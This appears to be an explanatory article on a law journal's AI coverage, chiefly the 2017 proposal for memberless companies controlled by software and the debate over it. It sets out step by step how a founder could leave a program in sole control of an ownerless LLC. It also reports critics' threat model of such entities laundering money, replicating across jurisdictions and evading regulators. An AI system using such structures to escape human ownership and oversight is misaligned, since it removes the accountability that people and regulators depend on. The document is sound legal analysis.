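# The Hastings Science and Technology Law Journal and its work on AI-run legal entities

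## What is the journal, and what has it published on AI?

The Hastings Science and Technology Law Journal, now the UC Law Science and Technology Journal, covers technology law and is based at UC Law San Francisco, a public law school in California. Under the usual legal view, software cannot own property or sign a contract. A program can place an order or move money, but the order and the money legally belong to the person or company using it. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, published in the journal, Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) argued that software could get around this limit by controlling a company. Because a company can already own property and sign contracts, controlling one would give software most of the powers of an owner and contracting party.

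### The company law behind the question

A legal person is anything, with or without a mind, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being is one, and so are companies, universities and cities.

Suppose Rosa and Karim want to open a bicycle repair shop. They file a short form with their state, pay a fee, and create a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of business entity. The company then rents the shop, owns the tools, holds the bank account, and can sue a customer who refuses to pay. If Rosa and Karim traded in their own names instead, the lease and the debts would be theirs personally.

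"Limited liability" means that a business's owners normally don't have to pay its debts with their own money. Suppose the shop closes with $20,000 in the bank and owes a parts supplier $60,000. The supplier can normally collect only the $20,000. Rosa and Karim lose whatever they put into the business but keep their savings and their homes. However, an owner who personally guaranteed the debt still has to pay it, and a mechanic who carelessly botches a brake repair is personally liable, whether or not they own the shop.

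Rosa and Karim are the owners, or members, of an LLC. Their operating agreement, a private contract between them, sets the company's internal rules. It might split the profits 60/40, require both signatures on any purchase over $5,000, and hand daily decisions to a manager who owns no share. The state does not normally ask to see the agreement, and American law leaves most of its terms to the members.

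Suppose the shop uses a program that reorders inner tubes whenever stock falls below twenty. Each order is a contract between the company and the supplier. The program is no more a party to that contract than the cash register is, and a much more capable program wouldn't be a party either.

### A general technology-law journal

The law school was called UC Hastings until 2023, and the journal changed its title to follow the school's. The school uses several versions of the journal's name. UC Law San Francisco lists it as the "UC Law Science and Technology Law Journal", with a second "Law" that the journal's own pages leave out. For volume 16, the school's repository cites one article to "Hastings Sci. & Tech. L.J." and another, *Weaponizing AI* (Black 2025), to "UC Law SF Sci. & Tech. Just. L.J." A search for the journal's articles therefore needs to cover both the old name and the new.

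Students edit the journal, as they do most American law reviews. Each volume has two issues, which generally come out in December and May, according to the Hastings Science & Technology Law Journal's *For Authors* page. A submissions committee and peer reviewers judge each manuscript on its content, writing, methodology, potential impact and fit, according to the UC Law Science and Technology Journal's *UCLSTJ Submissions* page. An older profile of the journal mentions a partnership with the school's Institute for Innovation Law, and campus symposiums with speakers from technology companies and regulators.

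AI is one of many subjects that the UC Law Science and Technology Journal covers. Its current profile lists startups, intellectual property, data privacy, biotechnology, clean technology and health policy, along with the effects of new technology on older fields such as contracts, antitrust and tax. Its most downloaded papers, according to its *Most Popular Papers* list, include ones on Amazon's use of its algorithms to extract profit, decompiling Super Mario, and Bitcoin. *Volume 15, Number 1* (2024) has articles on biopiracy, data privacy after the end of the federal abortion right, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces. The journal's AI articles are about how the law treats AI systems once people use them. It does not publish technical safety research, such as work on how to train, test or monitor a model.

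### Harm, likeness, competition and war

Several of these articles concern responsibility for what autonomous machines do. In *Volume 12, Number 2* (2021), Stefan Heiss sought the best liability rules for AI and drew lessons from the European Union's 2020 proposals. In *Volume 14, Number 1* (2023), Jake Feiler wrote about gaps in the criminal law, where most serious offences require a guilty mind, which a robot does not have. In *Volume 17, Number 2* (2026), Hee Jung Cho wrote about the standard of liability in autonomous robotic surgery. If a surgeon steers the instruments, a malpractice court can ask whether the surgeon took reasonable care, but if the machine operates unaided, the same injury looks more like a product defect, for which a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless.

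Erin McGuinness's article in the same issue, "It Wasn't Me", is about generative AI and the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. Generative models threaten that right because they can imitate a singer's voice without reproducing any particular recording, so copyright in the recording may not help. In *Volume 16, Number 1* (2025), Liubov Kirzhakova addresses the related worry of who controls a person's face, explaining what consumers need to know to protect their rights when businesses use facial recognition.

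In *Volume 16, Number 2* (2025), Andrew Dang rethinks how to define markets for generative AI in antitrust law. A court must decide which products belong to a market before it can decide whether a firm dominates that market.

*Applied Artificial Intelligence in Modern Warfare and National Security Policy* (Haney, 2020) has the most alarmed tone of the journal's articles on AI. Haney argued that the United States had fallen behind in military technology and depended on big technology companies to keep the peace, despite outspending Russia and China combined on defense. Haney cited a Chinese commitment of $150 billion toward leadership in AI, and open-source code that Chinese researchers published in 2019 for missile systems controlled by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Haney also criticized earlier legal scholars for dismissing military AI as science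 fiction. That criticism is more convincing than the claim that the United States had fallen behind, since a spending pledge and published code are weak evidence that China had a lead or a working weapon.

### The DABUS cases

The journal has published more than once on whether a machine can be an inventor. One example is Mimi S. Afshar's *Artificial Intelligence and Inventorship: Does the Patent Inventor Have to be Human?* (2022).

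The question reached the courts through DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. Its creator, Stephen Thaler, describes it as sentient. According to IPWatchdog's *Artificial Intelligence Inventor Asks If ‘WHO’ Can Be an Inventor* (2019), one set of neural networks generates ideas and a second set works out their consequences. Thaler credited DABUS with two inventions, a beverage container and a flashing device for search and rescue. He and the law professor Ryan Abbott filed patent applications around the world that named it as the inventor. In IPWatchdog's *Clause 8* (2022), Abbott noted that scientists were already using AI to identify problems and find solutions, and asked why the AI should not be named as the inventor when a human who did the same work would be.

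In *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* (2024), Matt Blaszczyk, then a research fellow at the University of Michigan Law School, argued that the law cannot and should not recognize an AI as an inventor. The paper begins with the courts, nearly all of which had ruled against Thaler.

In the United States, Thaler told the patent office that he had contributed nothing to the conception of the inventions. The office refused the applications, and in 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court had held in another context that the noun ordinarily means a human being, and the Federal Circuit found no sign that Congress meant otherwise. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

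Patently-O's *I am Individual* (2022) noted a weakness in this reading. Congress added the definition only in 2011, and nothing in the legislative history suggests that it wanted to exclude AI. But the rule is older than the definition, since the precedents Blaszczyk cites include a 1993 Federal Circuit decision that only natural persons, meaning human beings, can be inventors. The judges in that case were not thinking about inventive machines, which makes the precedent less decisive, though it does show that the court did not invent the human requirement to defeat Thaler.

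Blaszczyk puts more weight on what American law means by inventing. The test is conception, which courts treat as a mental act. The inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole invention as it will work in practice, so a general goal or research plan is not enough. Corporations also fail this test. A corporation can own a patent if the inventor assigns it, but American law has never allowed a corporation to be an inventor.

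The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023 under a different statute, the Patents Act 1977, which defines the inventor as the "actual deviser of the invention". The judges held unanimously that DABUS was "not a person at all, let alone a natural person". Thaler's fallback argument was that he should own what the machine produced because he owned the machine, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The court rejected this too, because the statute lists who may receive a patent and does not include the owner of an inventive machine.

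Judges in Australia and Germany disagreed among themselves. In Australia a single judge, Justice Beach, ruled for Thaler in 2021, asking, "Why cannot our own creations also create?" The full Federal Court reversed the ruling the next year, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. In Germany one panel of the Federal Patent Court held that an inventor must be human and named Thaler as the inventor, although he had said he was not. Another panel rejected that approach. In June 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that the inventor must be a natural person, but that a human contribution with a significant influence on the overall success is enough, even where the AI did most of the work. South Africa accepted DABUS as an inventor, but only for procedural reasons.

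### Why Blaszczyk thinks the courts were right

Blaszczyk argues that these rulings are correct readings of the statutes and also fit the purpose of patents. A patent is a bargain in which society grants a temporary monopoly and the inventor discloses the invention so that others can use it later. A machine is not a member of society and needs no reward to work, so it has nothing to bargain for. The natural objection is that the owners of machines do respond to rewards. Blaszczyk answers that investment in new technology is growing quickly without patents for artificial inventors. This addresses the incentive to build AI better than the incentive to disclose what it finds, because a firm that cannot patent a discovery may keep it secret.

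He also defends the figure of the lone human inventor, while conceding that it is largely a myth, since most inventions come from groups. In his view the myth is useful because it gives the public a reason to tolerate monopolies, and without it a patent looks like just a business privilege. Recognising DABUS would leave out all the people whose work goes into an AI system, rather than correct the myth by crediting them.

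Blaszczyk criticises Thaler most sharply for inconsistency, because Thaler presents DABUS as a sentient being but asks for the patents himself. He observes that if the machine were a person, this would be unpaid, involuntary labour. Even Justice Beach, the judge most sympathetic to DABUS, held that a machine could be an inventor but could not apply for or receive a patent.

The doctrinal half of the article is stronger. Courts in different countries reached almost the same answer under different statutes, and a change would have to come from legislatures. The practical problem is inventions in which AI did much of the work and a human did some. Guidance from the American patent office, USPTO (2024), allowed a patent if a human had "significantly contributed", a test modeled on joint inventorship, and Blaszczyk welcomed it. The office replaced that approach in 2025 and now treats AI as a sophisticated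 laboratory tool. The patent law firm Sterne Kessler warns in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* that some of the resulting patents may be invalid from the day they issue. This is a real risk under the rules Blaszczyk defends, because a patent can be struck down for naming someone who did not conceive the invention. The firm wants owners to be able to file without naming any inventor, which would also suit clients who use AI to design drugs.

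In the DABUS litigation, the European Patent Office held in 2020 that AI systems have no rights because they have no legal personality. It reasoned that anything that is not human becomes a legal person only through a legal fiction, which legislation or settled case law must create, and that neither had created one for AI. Legislation created one for companies long ago. Nothing in the inventorship cases would stop an LLC from buying a patent from its human inventor, even if software made the LLC's decisions. Blaszczyk's broader plea to keep human beings at the center of the law would count against such a company, but the statutes he relies on would not. The 2017 article by Bayern and colleagues appears to be the only one in the journal on entities run by software; six issues from 2021 to 2026 contain no other.

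## How does the 2017 article put software in charge of a company?

The technique goes back to Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University whose first degree was in computer science. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with the problem of where a program could keep its money. A bank account must be in the name of a person or an organization, but anyone or anything that holds the right cryptographic key can spend bitcoin. A program could therefore charge customers, pay its own bills and become "independently wealthy". One of the essay's examples is a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to restock them.

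A program that holds coins still has no recognized place in court or in contract law. To give it one, Bayern proposed a company without owners. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had imagined something similar in 1986, a corporation that bought back all its own shares. Bayern found a simpler way to do this with an LLC. Suppose the last surviving parent in a family's LLC dies, and the children have thirty days to decide whether to join. During those days the company has no members, but it still exists and owns the family's assets.

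Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern noticed that this limit is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot override. If founders can remove the limit in their agreement, the company can remain a zero-member LLC forever. Other scholars dispute this reading. If it is right, only one state needs to allow such companies, because under the American internal affairs doctrine, a company's internal governance follows the law of the state where it was formed.

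Bayern turned this into a general method in a 2015 essay for the Stanford Technology Law Review, which a European journal reprinted as *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016). Daniel Häusermann, a Swiss company lawyer, responded with *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, which tested the idea against Swiss law. The 2017 article extended the comparison to Germany and the United Kingdom. Bayern and Häusermann wrote it with Thomas Burri, who taught international and European law at St. Gallen; Florian Möslein, a professor of business law at Marburg; and two Cambridge academics, Thomas D. Grant and Richard Williams.

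Bayern and colleagues list several risks but say they take no view on whether such companies are desirable, a point Burri repeated in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*. Still, they call the article a "blueprint" for entrepreneurs as well as regulators in its subtitle, and the American part is specific enough for a founder to try.

### The equivalence principle

The method rests on what Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle, which holds that a company's governing agreement can adopt the states or outputs of any system as the company's acts. The 2015 essay put it more abstractly: "Agreements are isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that the two have the same structure.

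The bicycle shop from the previous section shows why this might be true. The law enforces Rosa and Karim's operating agreement, so whatever the agreement treats as a company decision is legally the company's decision. The agreement can make a decision depend on an outside fact, such as by committing the shop to replace its van once the odometer passes 150,000 miles. A program's output is also an outside fact, so the agreement can commit the shop to buying whatever the program selects. By the same logic, it could make every company decision depend on the program's output.

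The program remains a tool of the company, not a legal person or even an employee. It is like the shop's reordering program, except that the company has agreed to do whatever it indicates.

The software also doesn't need to be intelligent. In a post for Cambridge University Press about the 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern wrote that "even the simplest software" can have a role in the legal system. An odometer could run a company on the same legal basis as a highly capable AI system. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a system is clever or independent enough to qualify, but the principle also doesn't screen out bad programs.

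### Five steps to an ownerless company

One of the article's two examples is an automated cloud-storage service. Customers pay online, perhaps in cryptocurrency, and upload their files. The program rents space from providers such as Amazon or Oracle, keeps track of the files and returns them on request. Suppose an engineer named Ines wrote the program and owns the server it runs on. She would follow these steps:

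1. Ines files the state's paperwork and creates an LLC of the type that its members manage. As the only member, she owns the company and makes its decisions. The server and the program still belong to her personally.

2. She enters into an operating agreement for the company. The company itself can be the other party, with Ines acting for it. She still owns everything and decides everything.

3. In that agreement, Ines provides that the company will act as the program determines, subject to any conditions she wants to add. When the program accepts a customer's order, the company has made a contract, and when it reserves space at Amazon, the company owes Amazon the money. The program now makes the decisions, but Ines still owns the company and can change the agreement.

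4. Ines transfers the server to the company, along with her rights in the program. The company now owns the equipment, Ines owns the company, and the program decides what both the company and the equipment do.

5. Ines withdraws as a member. The company still owns the server and the program still makes the decisions, but nobody owns the company.

Until the fifth step, a human can reverse everything. The fifth step makes the arrangement independent, and most of the legal doubt concerns that step. New York's statute gives the step some support by letting an LLC go without members for 180 days, or for any other period that the operating agreement provides.

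Bayern chooses the LLC because it is flexible. The model statute for ordinary American corporations requires shares with voting rights and, by default, a board of human directors. A partnership needs two people to start it, and a general partnership leaves its partners liable for its debts.

The essays of 2014 and 2015 add practical details. With no owner to collect a profit, the service could charge customers only what it costs to run. Bayern compares such a business to a nonprofit, and suggests that a programmer might set one up for the technical challenge, or that future customers might fund it to get a cheaper service. If a customer sued over lost files, the program would have to recognize the court papers and hire a lawyer. Bayern concedes that the software of 2014 probably could not work out how to respond, and proposes that states require such companies to pay an annual fee and keep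 a digital address for legal documents. Even after leaving, Ines would be liable for her own negligence, such as releasing a dangerous program, just as the careless mechanic in the bicycle shop would be for his.

The 2015 essay also has a fallback for states that require an LLC to have at least one member. Ines could create two LLCs, both under the program's control, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would then have a member, and no human would own either. Corporate statutes often prevent this by denying votes to shares that two companies hold in each other, but Bayern found no similar rule for LLCs. A simpler option is to keep a human member who has no power under the agreement.

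The article's other example is a perpetual archive modeled on the Internet Archive, the digital library that Brewster Kahle founded in 1996. The Internet Archive is a nonprofit with a board and employees, but Bayern and colleagues imagine a wealthy founder who does not trust future managers to keep to the mission and so leaves the money and the work to software. This founder has a stronger reason than Ines to take the fifth step, because the whole purpose is to stop anyone from changing the mission later.

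### Germany: a company that loses its last member

Since 1980, a single person has been able to form a GmbH, Germany's limited liability company, but nobody can form one without members. Bayern and colleagues therefore look at how an existing GmbH could lose its only member. The company might buy its own shares, inherit them under the member's will, or cancel them. German lawyers call the result a *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a "no-man" company.

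Scholars have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH can exist without members. Max Hachenburg claimed in an article that year that it could do so indefinitely, and a few later scholars agree. Others hold that any transaction that would remove the last member is void. That view is hard to maintain when the last member is removed by operation of law, as can happen when a company inherits its own shares. Most scholars accept that a memberless GmbH can exist, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. They disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically, unless a resolution keeps the company going, or whether someone has a duty to start it.

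Opponents of a permanent memberless GmbH say that a company based on membership must have members, an argument the article calls "somewhat circular". They also worry that founders would use the GmbH to evade the separate law of foundations. The objection that matters most for software is that a company without members has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues answer that an autonomous system can make decisions itself, and so could fill this role.

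This answer addresses the worry that the company would be paralyzed, but German law also specifies who makes certain decisions. Under the *Limited Liability Companies Act*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's official English translation, the shareholders appoint and dismiss the directors and approve the annual accounts, unless the company's articles of association provide otherwise. The directors represent the company in court and in its dealings with others, and only a natural person can be a director. The article concedes that this last rule is a bigger problem. It mentions constitutional challenges to the rule, but also a January 2016 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar one. The current text of *§ 6 Directors* still requires directors to be human.

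The article wrongly says that the sole member of a GmbH must be a natural person, because the statute says that "one person or several persons" may form one. In German law a company is also a person. The version of the statute in force in July 2017 set out how to list a shareholder that is a company, and the current *§ 40 List of shareholders, authorisation to issue statutory instruments* refers to a shareholder that "is a legal person". A guide to one-person GmbHs from DATEV (2024), a German provider of software and publications for tax advisers, says explicitly that the single member can be either a natural or a legal person.

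With this correction, Germany is more open to the technique than the article suggests. A founder could make a software-run American LLC the sole shareholder of a GmbH instead of removing the last member. The GmbH would then always have a member, so the debate that began in 1915 would not arise. The GmbH would still need a human director, but the LLC could appoint that director, restrict their powers and dismiss them at any time. It is unclear whether a German court would accept such an LLC as a shareholder.

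### Switzerland: a foundation with human trustees

Every Swiss private-law entity needs a supreme governing body made up of humans. For a stock corporation this is the board of directors, and for an LLC it is one or more managing officers. Both forms also need at least one member. A corporation cannot vote its own shares, so if it owned all of them, nobody could vote at the annual shareholders' meeting. Swiss law prohibits circular ownership through subsidiaries for the same reason.

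Software could still run the business from day to day if a human director agreed, but that director would take on considerable risk. A board that properly delegates management to human managers is liable only for carelessness in choosing, instructing and supervising them. Bayern and colleagues warn that Swiss courts might not extend this protection to a board that delegates to software, and might treat the directors as if they had made every decision themselves. A shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, but the arrangement would then require a shareholder with money as well as a cooperative director.

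The foundation is a better fit because it never has members. A founder sets aside property for a stated purpose, and the foundation owns that property. The foundation can run a business, though not just to make a profit. Its purpose can be eccentric, but somebody has to benefit. The storage service would qualify because it serves its users, and the archive because it serves the public. A foundation that ran a program purely for the program's sake might fail because it had no beneficiary.

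Even so, Swiss authorities require the foundation to have at least three human trustees, who risk liability for the decisions they let the software make, and a government body supervises the foundation permanently. These requirements would be burdens for Ines. The archive's founder might mind them less, since state supervisors also help keep a foundation to its purpose, although the three trustees are the sort of people that founder wanted to avoid.

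### The United Kingdom: a partnership of companies

A British company must have at least one human director, so software cannot run one alone. The limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible. It is a legal person and protects its members from its debts, but it doesn't need a board, and its members' agreement can be private and even unwritten. It needs at least two members, and both can be companies.

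In the version that Bayern and colleagues prefer, two companies form an LLP and agree to treat the program's acts as the LLP's own. For the storage service, the LLP would own the server and contract with customers, the two companies would own the LLP, and the program would make the everyday decisions. The companies would still have to approve the accounts and file returns. If they are British companies, each also has a human director, so people would remain involved one level above the LLP.

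In the more speculative version, both companies withdraw at the same moment. A member who knowingly carried on alone for more than six months would become personally liable for the LLP's debts, but if both leave together, the rule applies to no one. No rule automatically dissolves the LLP either. The article nonetheless predicts that the LLP would be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up even if it were solvent. Without members, it could not approve its accounts, and after enough missed filings the registrar could strike it off.

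The authors take some encouragement from *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), in which the British courts accepted what was really a one-person company, although many people had believed the statute did not allow it. But Salomon's company had a human being behind it whom creditors and officials could find, and a memberless LLP would not have one.

Since 2017 the British rules have moved toward more human involvement. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors of other companies, but the ban, which the article treated as forthcoming, still has not taken effect. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought into force only the government's power to make exceptions. According to the accountancy firm Lanop (2026), the restrictions on overseas corporate directors had no firm timetable as of August 2026. A legal guide on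 Mondaq predicts an exception for British entities whose own directors are all humans with verified identities, so a software-run American LLC would not qualify.

Since 18 November 2025, new company directors and LLP members have had to verify their identities with Companies House, the British company register, according to Ashfords' *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2025). The law firm Travers Smith notes that a director who has not done so must not act as one, and that failing to comply is a criminal offence. The two-company LLP is still possible, but the British companies behind it now need directors with verified identities.

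### How the authors rank the four systems

Bayern and colleagues rank the American LLC clearly first because it is the most flexible form they studied. They do not give an explicit order for the rest. A British LLP can in theory exist without members, but it is uncertain for how long. A Swiss foundation can lawfully do so permanently, but it must always have trustees. They are most skeptical about the GmbH, which they say would need a human member as a chaperone. Read correctly, German law requires a human director instead. One director is a lighter requirement than three trustees under state supervision, so the GmbH arguably belongs above the Swiss foundation. They add that an American LLC might simply do business abroad, but that it is unclear how far other countries would tolerate one with software in charge.

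## Would such a company be valid, and would it be dangerous?

The American version of the technique depends on what happens after the last owner leaves. Ines, the engineer in the previous section, puts a program in charge of her cloud-storage LLC and then withdraws as its only member. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Unless Ines's operating agreement changes this rule, her company will start to shut down three months after she leaves.

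### Can the agreement remove the deadline?

Bayern argues that Ines could lengthen or delete the 90-day deadline because the uniform act's list of fixed rules includes a court's power to dissolve a company but not this deadline. The best evidence for this view is an official comment on the 2013 version, which says the rules in the dissolution section are defaults that members can replace, except for dissolution by a court or a state agency.

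New York's statute is harder to interpret. An LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", with an exception that lasts for 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", counted from the event that ended the last membership. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern reads this as explicit permission for an LLC to exist without members. But in a footnote to *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), he describes the same period as a time limit for appointing a new member. That reading gives weaker support for an LLC without members, even though an agreement might set a very long limit.

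Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, discusses the same provisions in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). In a footnote, Fagan argues that the uniform act's drafters listed some dissolution rules as fixed and left this one out, so they probably meant to let founders change it. Fagan quotes the New York statute from Bayern's 2015 essay. Yet in the main text, Fagan calls companies without human managers "likely prohibited" and describes their lawfulness beyond 90 days as uncertain. That caution is hard to reconcile with the footnote, unless Fagan expects courts to resist the literal text.

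Ines could also use the fallback from Bayern's 2015 essay, two LLCs that own each other, so that the 90-day deadline would never start running. Lynn LoPucki, a UCLA law professor and the technique's most alarmed critic, called Bayern's reading of both statutes "questionable" in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but accepted that the paired companies would work.

### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in detail against Bayern's reading, first in three online essays in 2017 and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Bayern quoted and answered his main arguments in a 2019 essay.

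Scherer relies most on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless." Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute covers LLCs that lose their last member without dissolving. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes the model acts, has also told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

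Scherer also argues that New York's statute suggests managers must be human because it refers to a manager as "him or her". This argument is weak because American companies have managed other companies for decades, and legislatures often use the same pronouns in provisions that plainly cover companies.

Bayern also points out that some LLCs already exist for a time without members. Virginia lets an LLC start with none and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves. The uniform act allows "shelf" companies, which lawyers create in advance and keep until a client needs one. Bayern acknowledges that these differ from Ines's company, since a shelf company is meant to get a member eventually and Ines wants hers never to have one again.

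Even if Scherer is right about the deadline, dissolution would only begin a winding-up period, in which the company settles its affairs and can still sue and be sued. Winding up can take years, and Bayern argues that software could run the company in the meantime. Scherer cited a 1934 New York decision for the view that dissolution extinguishes a corporation, but the state's highest court reversed that decision in 1935.

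### Would a court refuse anyway?

Bayern thinks a simpler objection lies behind these textual arguments: a court would find a company run by a robot absurd and look for a way to stop it. Bayern accepts that courts should avoid readings that lead to bad results, but doubts they would find a good reason to intervene here.

The answer depends partly on when the company is challenged. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company and sue. The neighbors have lost nothing, and the seller already has the money. If the company were an online service, it might have made millions of contracts by then, and a court would be reluctant to undo them all. This is a good argument against people who merely dislike the arrangement, but it is less convincing if the company has cheated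 a customer, because a court would then have a sympathetic plaintiff and a reason to look closely at how the company works.

Bayern also argues that courts could not sensibly distinguish LLCs with no members from LLCs whose members have no practical control. In the Oxford post, Bayern asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. In a similar example from the longer 2019 essay, a founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 votes for any new business decision or amendment. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to vote no. That leaves at most 980 votes in favor, so the human owners can't change anything the program does.

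The comparison shows that a rule requiring human members would achieve little. It does not prove that a company with no members is valid, since legislatures often impose requirements that are easy to meet on paper. The powerless members can also ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked LLC, a right that nobody has in Ines's company. But courts rarely agree, and a founder could pay members to promise not to ask.

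Bayern relies on the internal affairs doctrine, under which only one state has to accept the technique. The doctrine would not exempt the company from other laws. A state where the company did business could still regulate it, and its customers could still sue.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an ownerless LLC run by software is valid. In 2017, Bayern and his coauthors knew of no litigation over their British versions either. Bayern's reading of the uniform act is the better one, but a cautious founder would use the paired companies.

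### Why LoPucki expects crime first

LoPucki agrees with Bayern that software can control a company, and regards this as a threat to human survival. LoPucki calls a company that an algorithm controls without any human an algorithmic entity, and blames four features of corporate law for making such entities hard to stop:

1. Algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. To test this in Delaware, LoPucki formed a corporation whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC, and the state accepted the filing.

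2. A company can switch to the law of another state or country without moving its operations, so it can leave when regulators become stricter.

3. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki cites an experiment by the researcher J.C. Sharman, who asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for him. Seventeen were willing to do it without independent proof of his identity. He eventually obtained a Nevada corporation with an account at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driver's license with an old address.

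4. Governments compete to sell company registrations. Filing fees and franchise taxes made up 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that banned algorithmic entities would lose business to states that allowed them.

The claim about corporations is the most doubtful. Fagan and *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, both say that humans must run corporations. A filing office's approval is also much weaker evidence than a court ruling. But LoPucki offers a practical way around laws that require a human director, such as Germany's and Britain's. In many countries, a company's owner can hire a nominee director who signs whatever the owner wants, and a software-controlled owner could do the same. Two such nominees each appeared as a director of more than 4,000 companies.

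LoPucki expects criminals to benefit first because they gain the most from leaving humans out. A lawful storage service with no managers saves on salaries, but a criminal business with no managers also removes the people police could arrest. In LoPucki's most lurid example, a program matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through shell companies. The people who launch such programs might also escape blame. If someone tells a program only to maximize profit and it later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that its creator intended it.

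Software can already commit crimes without a company, but LoPucki explains that an LLC would let it spend the proceeds in the ordinary economy. Ransomware can lock a victim's files and collect a payment in bitcoin, but it cannot easily lease an office, open a bank account or go to court. A fake human identity might help, but creating one is itself a crime, and people eventually expect to meet the person. An LLC is legal and familiar, and nobody is surprised when it sends a different representative each time.

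Bayern's 2015 essay had argued that the technique adds little danger, because software can already do most of these things with one willing human helper. LoPucki gives three reasons to worry more when there is no helper. A program might have none of the limits that even an unscrupulous person usually has. The threat of prison can't deter it. And it can copy itself into new companies within hours, while a human criminal has to recruit and trust more people.

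LoPucki illustrates the advantage of copying by imagining ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. If a program had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65 percent.

These arguments make abuse plausible, but LoPucki gives no example of an algorithmic entity that has committed a crime. LoPucki also overstates the point about deterrence, because the threat of seizure could still affect the choices of a program that needs money and servers to pursue its goal. The argument about accountability is stronger, since seizing a company's assets does not compensate victims once the money is gone.

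Fagan is concerned about tax, a more ordinary problem. If nobody can trace the owner of an automated tax-preparation service, its profits may go untaxed, and it can undercut competitors that pay tax. Fagan would assign ownerless software to its creator where possible, and otherwise to whoever first takes control of it. If nobody wants it, he would offer bounties.

### Bayern's answer

In his 2019 essay, Bayern defends the validity of these companies and leaves their overall benefits and dangers for another time. But he argues that courts should punish specific abuses instead of rejecting the legal form. Ordinary LLCs have helped people hide who owns expensive property, and nobody concludes that LLC statutes are absurd.

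When the book *Autonomous Organizations* came out, an interviewer asked Bayern about the worry that software would have too much control. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’* (2021), Bayern replied that the book concerns only basic private-law powers, such as making contracts and owning property, and does not claim that software should have political rights. Different legal persons can have different powers; corporations, for example, cannot marry.

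This answers the fear that robots will gain the rights of citizens, but not LoPucki's concern about a criminal program, which needs exactly the powers that Bayern would give it. Bayern (2021) also wrote, in the Journal of Corporation Law, that flexible business entities provide "workarounds" to many legal restrictions, which is close to LoPucki's complaint.

Bayern and LoPucki have also come to agree that these companies would be very hard to prevent. In the 2015 essay, Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend" LLC statutes if they disliked the technique. LoPucki replied that competition between states made such changes practically impossible. By 2021, Bayern also thought prevention would be very hard, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set up such a company. They still disagree about whether this is bad. In the interview, Bayern says that Vermont and Wyoming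 have passed laws friendly to such structures, and he treats this as a sign that regulators are embracing them.

### The problems in the 2017 article

Most of this debate is about essays that Bayern wrote alone, so it offers little evidence about the influence of the 2017 article. LoPucki introduces the technique through Bayern's 2014 and 2015 essays, but also thanks two of the 2017 co-authors, Burri and Häusermann, for their help. Fagan's discussion of ownerless companies relies on the same two essays, and Fagan cites the Hastings journal for a different article, Blaszczyk's on AI inventors. One passage that Scherer and Bayern argue over comes from the 2014 essay. Bayern's reply to Scherer lists the 2017 article last, as a discussion of variants under English, German and Swiss law.

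Bayern and colleagues discuss four problems that software-run companies could create, including whether the companies would have constitutional rights. A court might give them the same rights as any other company, give them none on the theory that companies have rights only because people act through them, or protect their property but not their speech in elections. LoPucki assumes something close to the first answer and warns that algorithmic entities could spend money to influence the debate over their own regulation.

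The article also expresses unease about using temporary rules to create something permanent. The law lets a company survive without its owners for a while so that someone can pay its creditors and close it properly. Keeping a company running forever under those rules is a very different purpose. The article raises the questions of whether there should be time limits and whether a company in this state could make new contracts. The second question matters for Bayern's later argument that software could run a dissolved LLC, because a storage service, for example, would not stay in business for long if it could only finish its old contracts.

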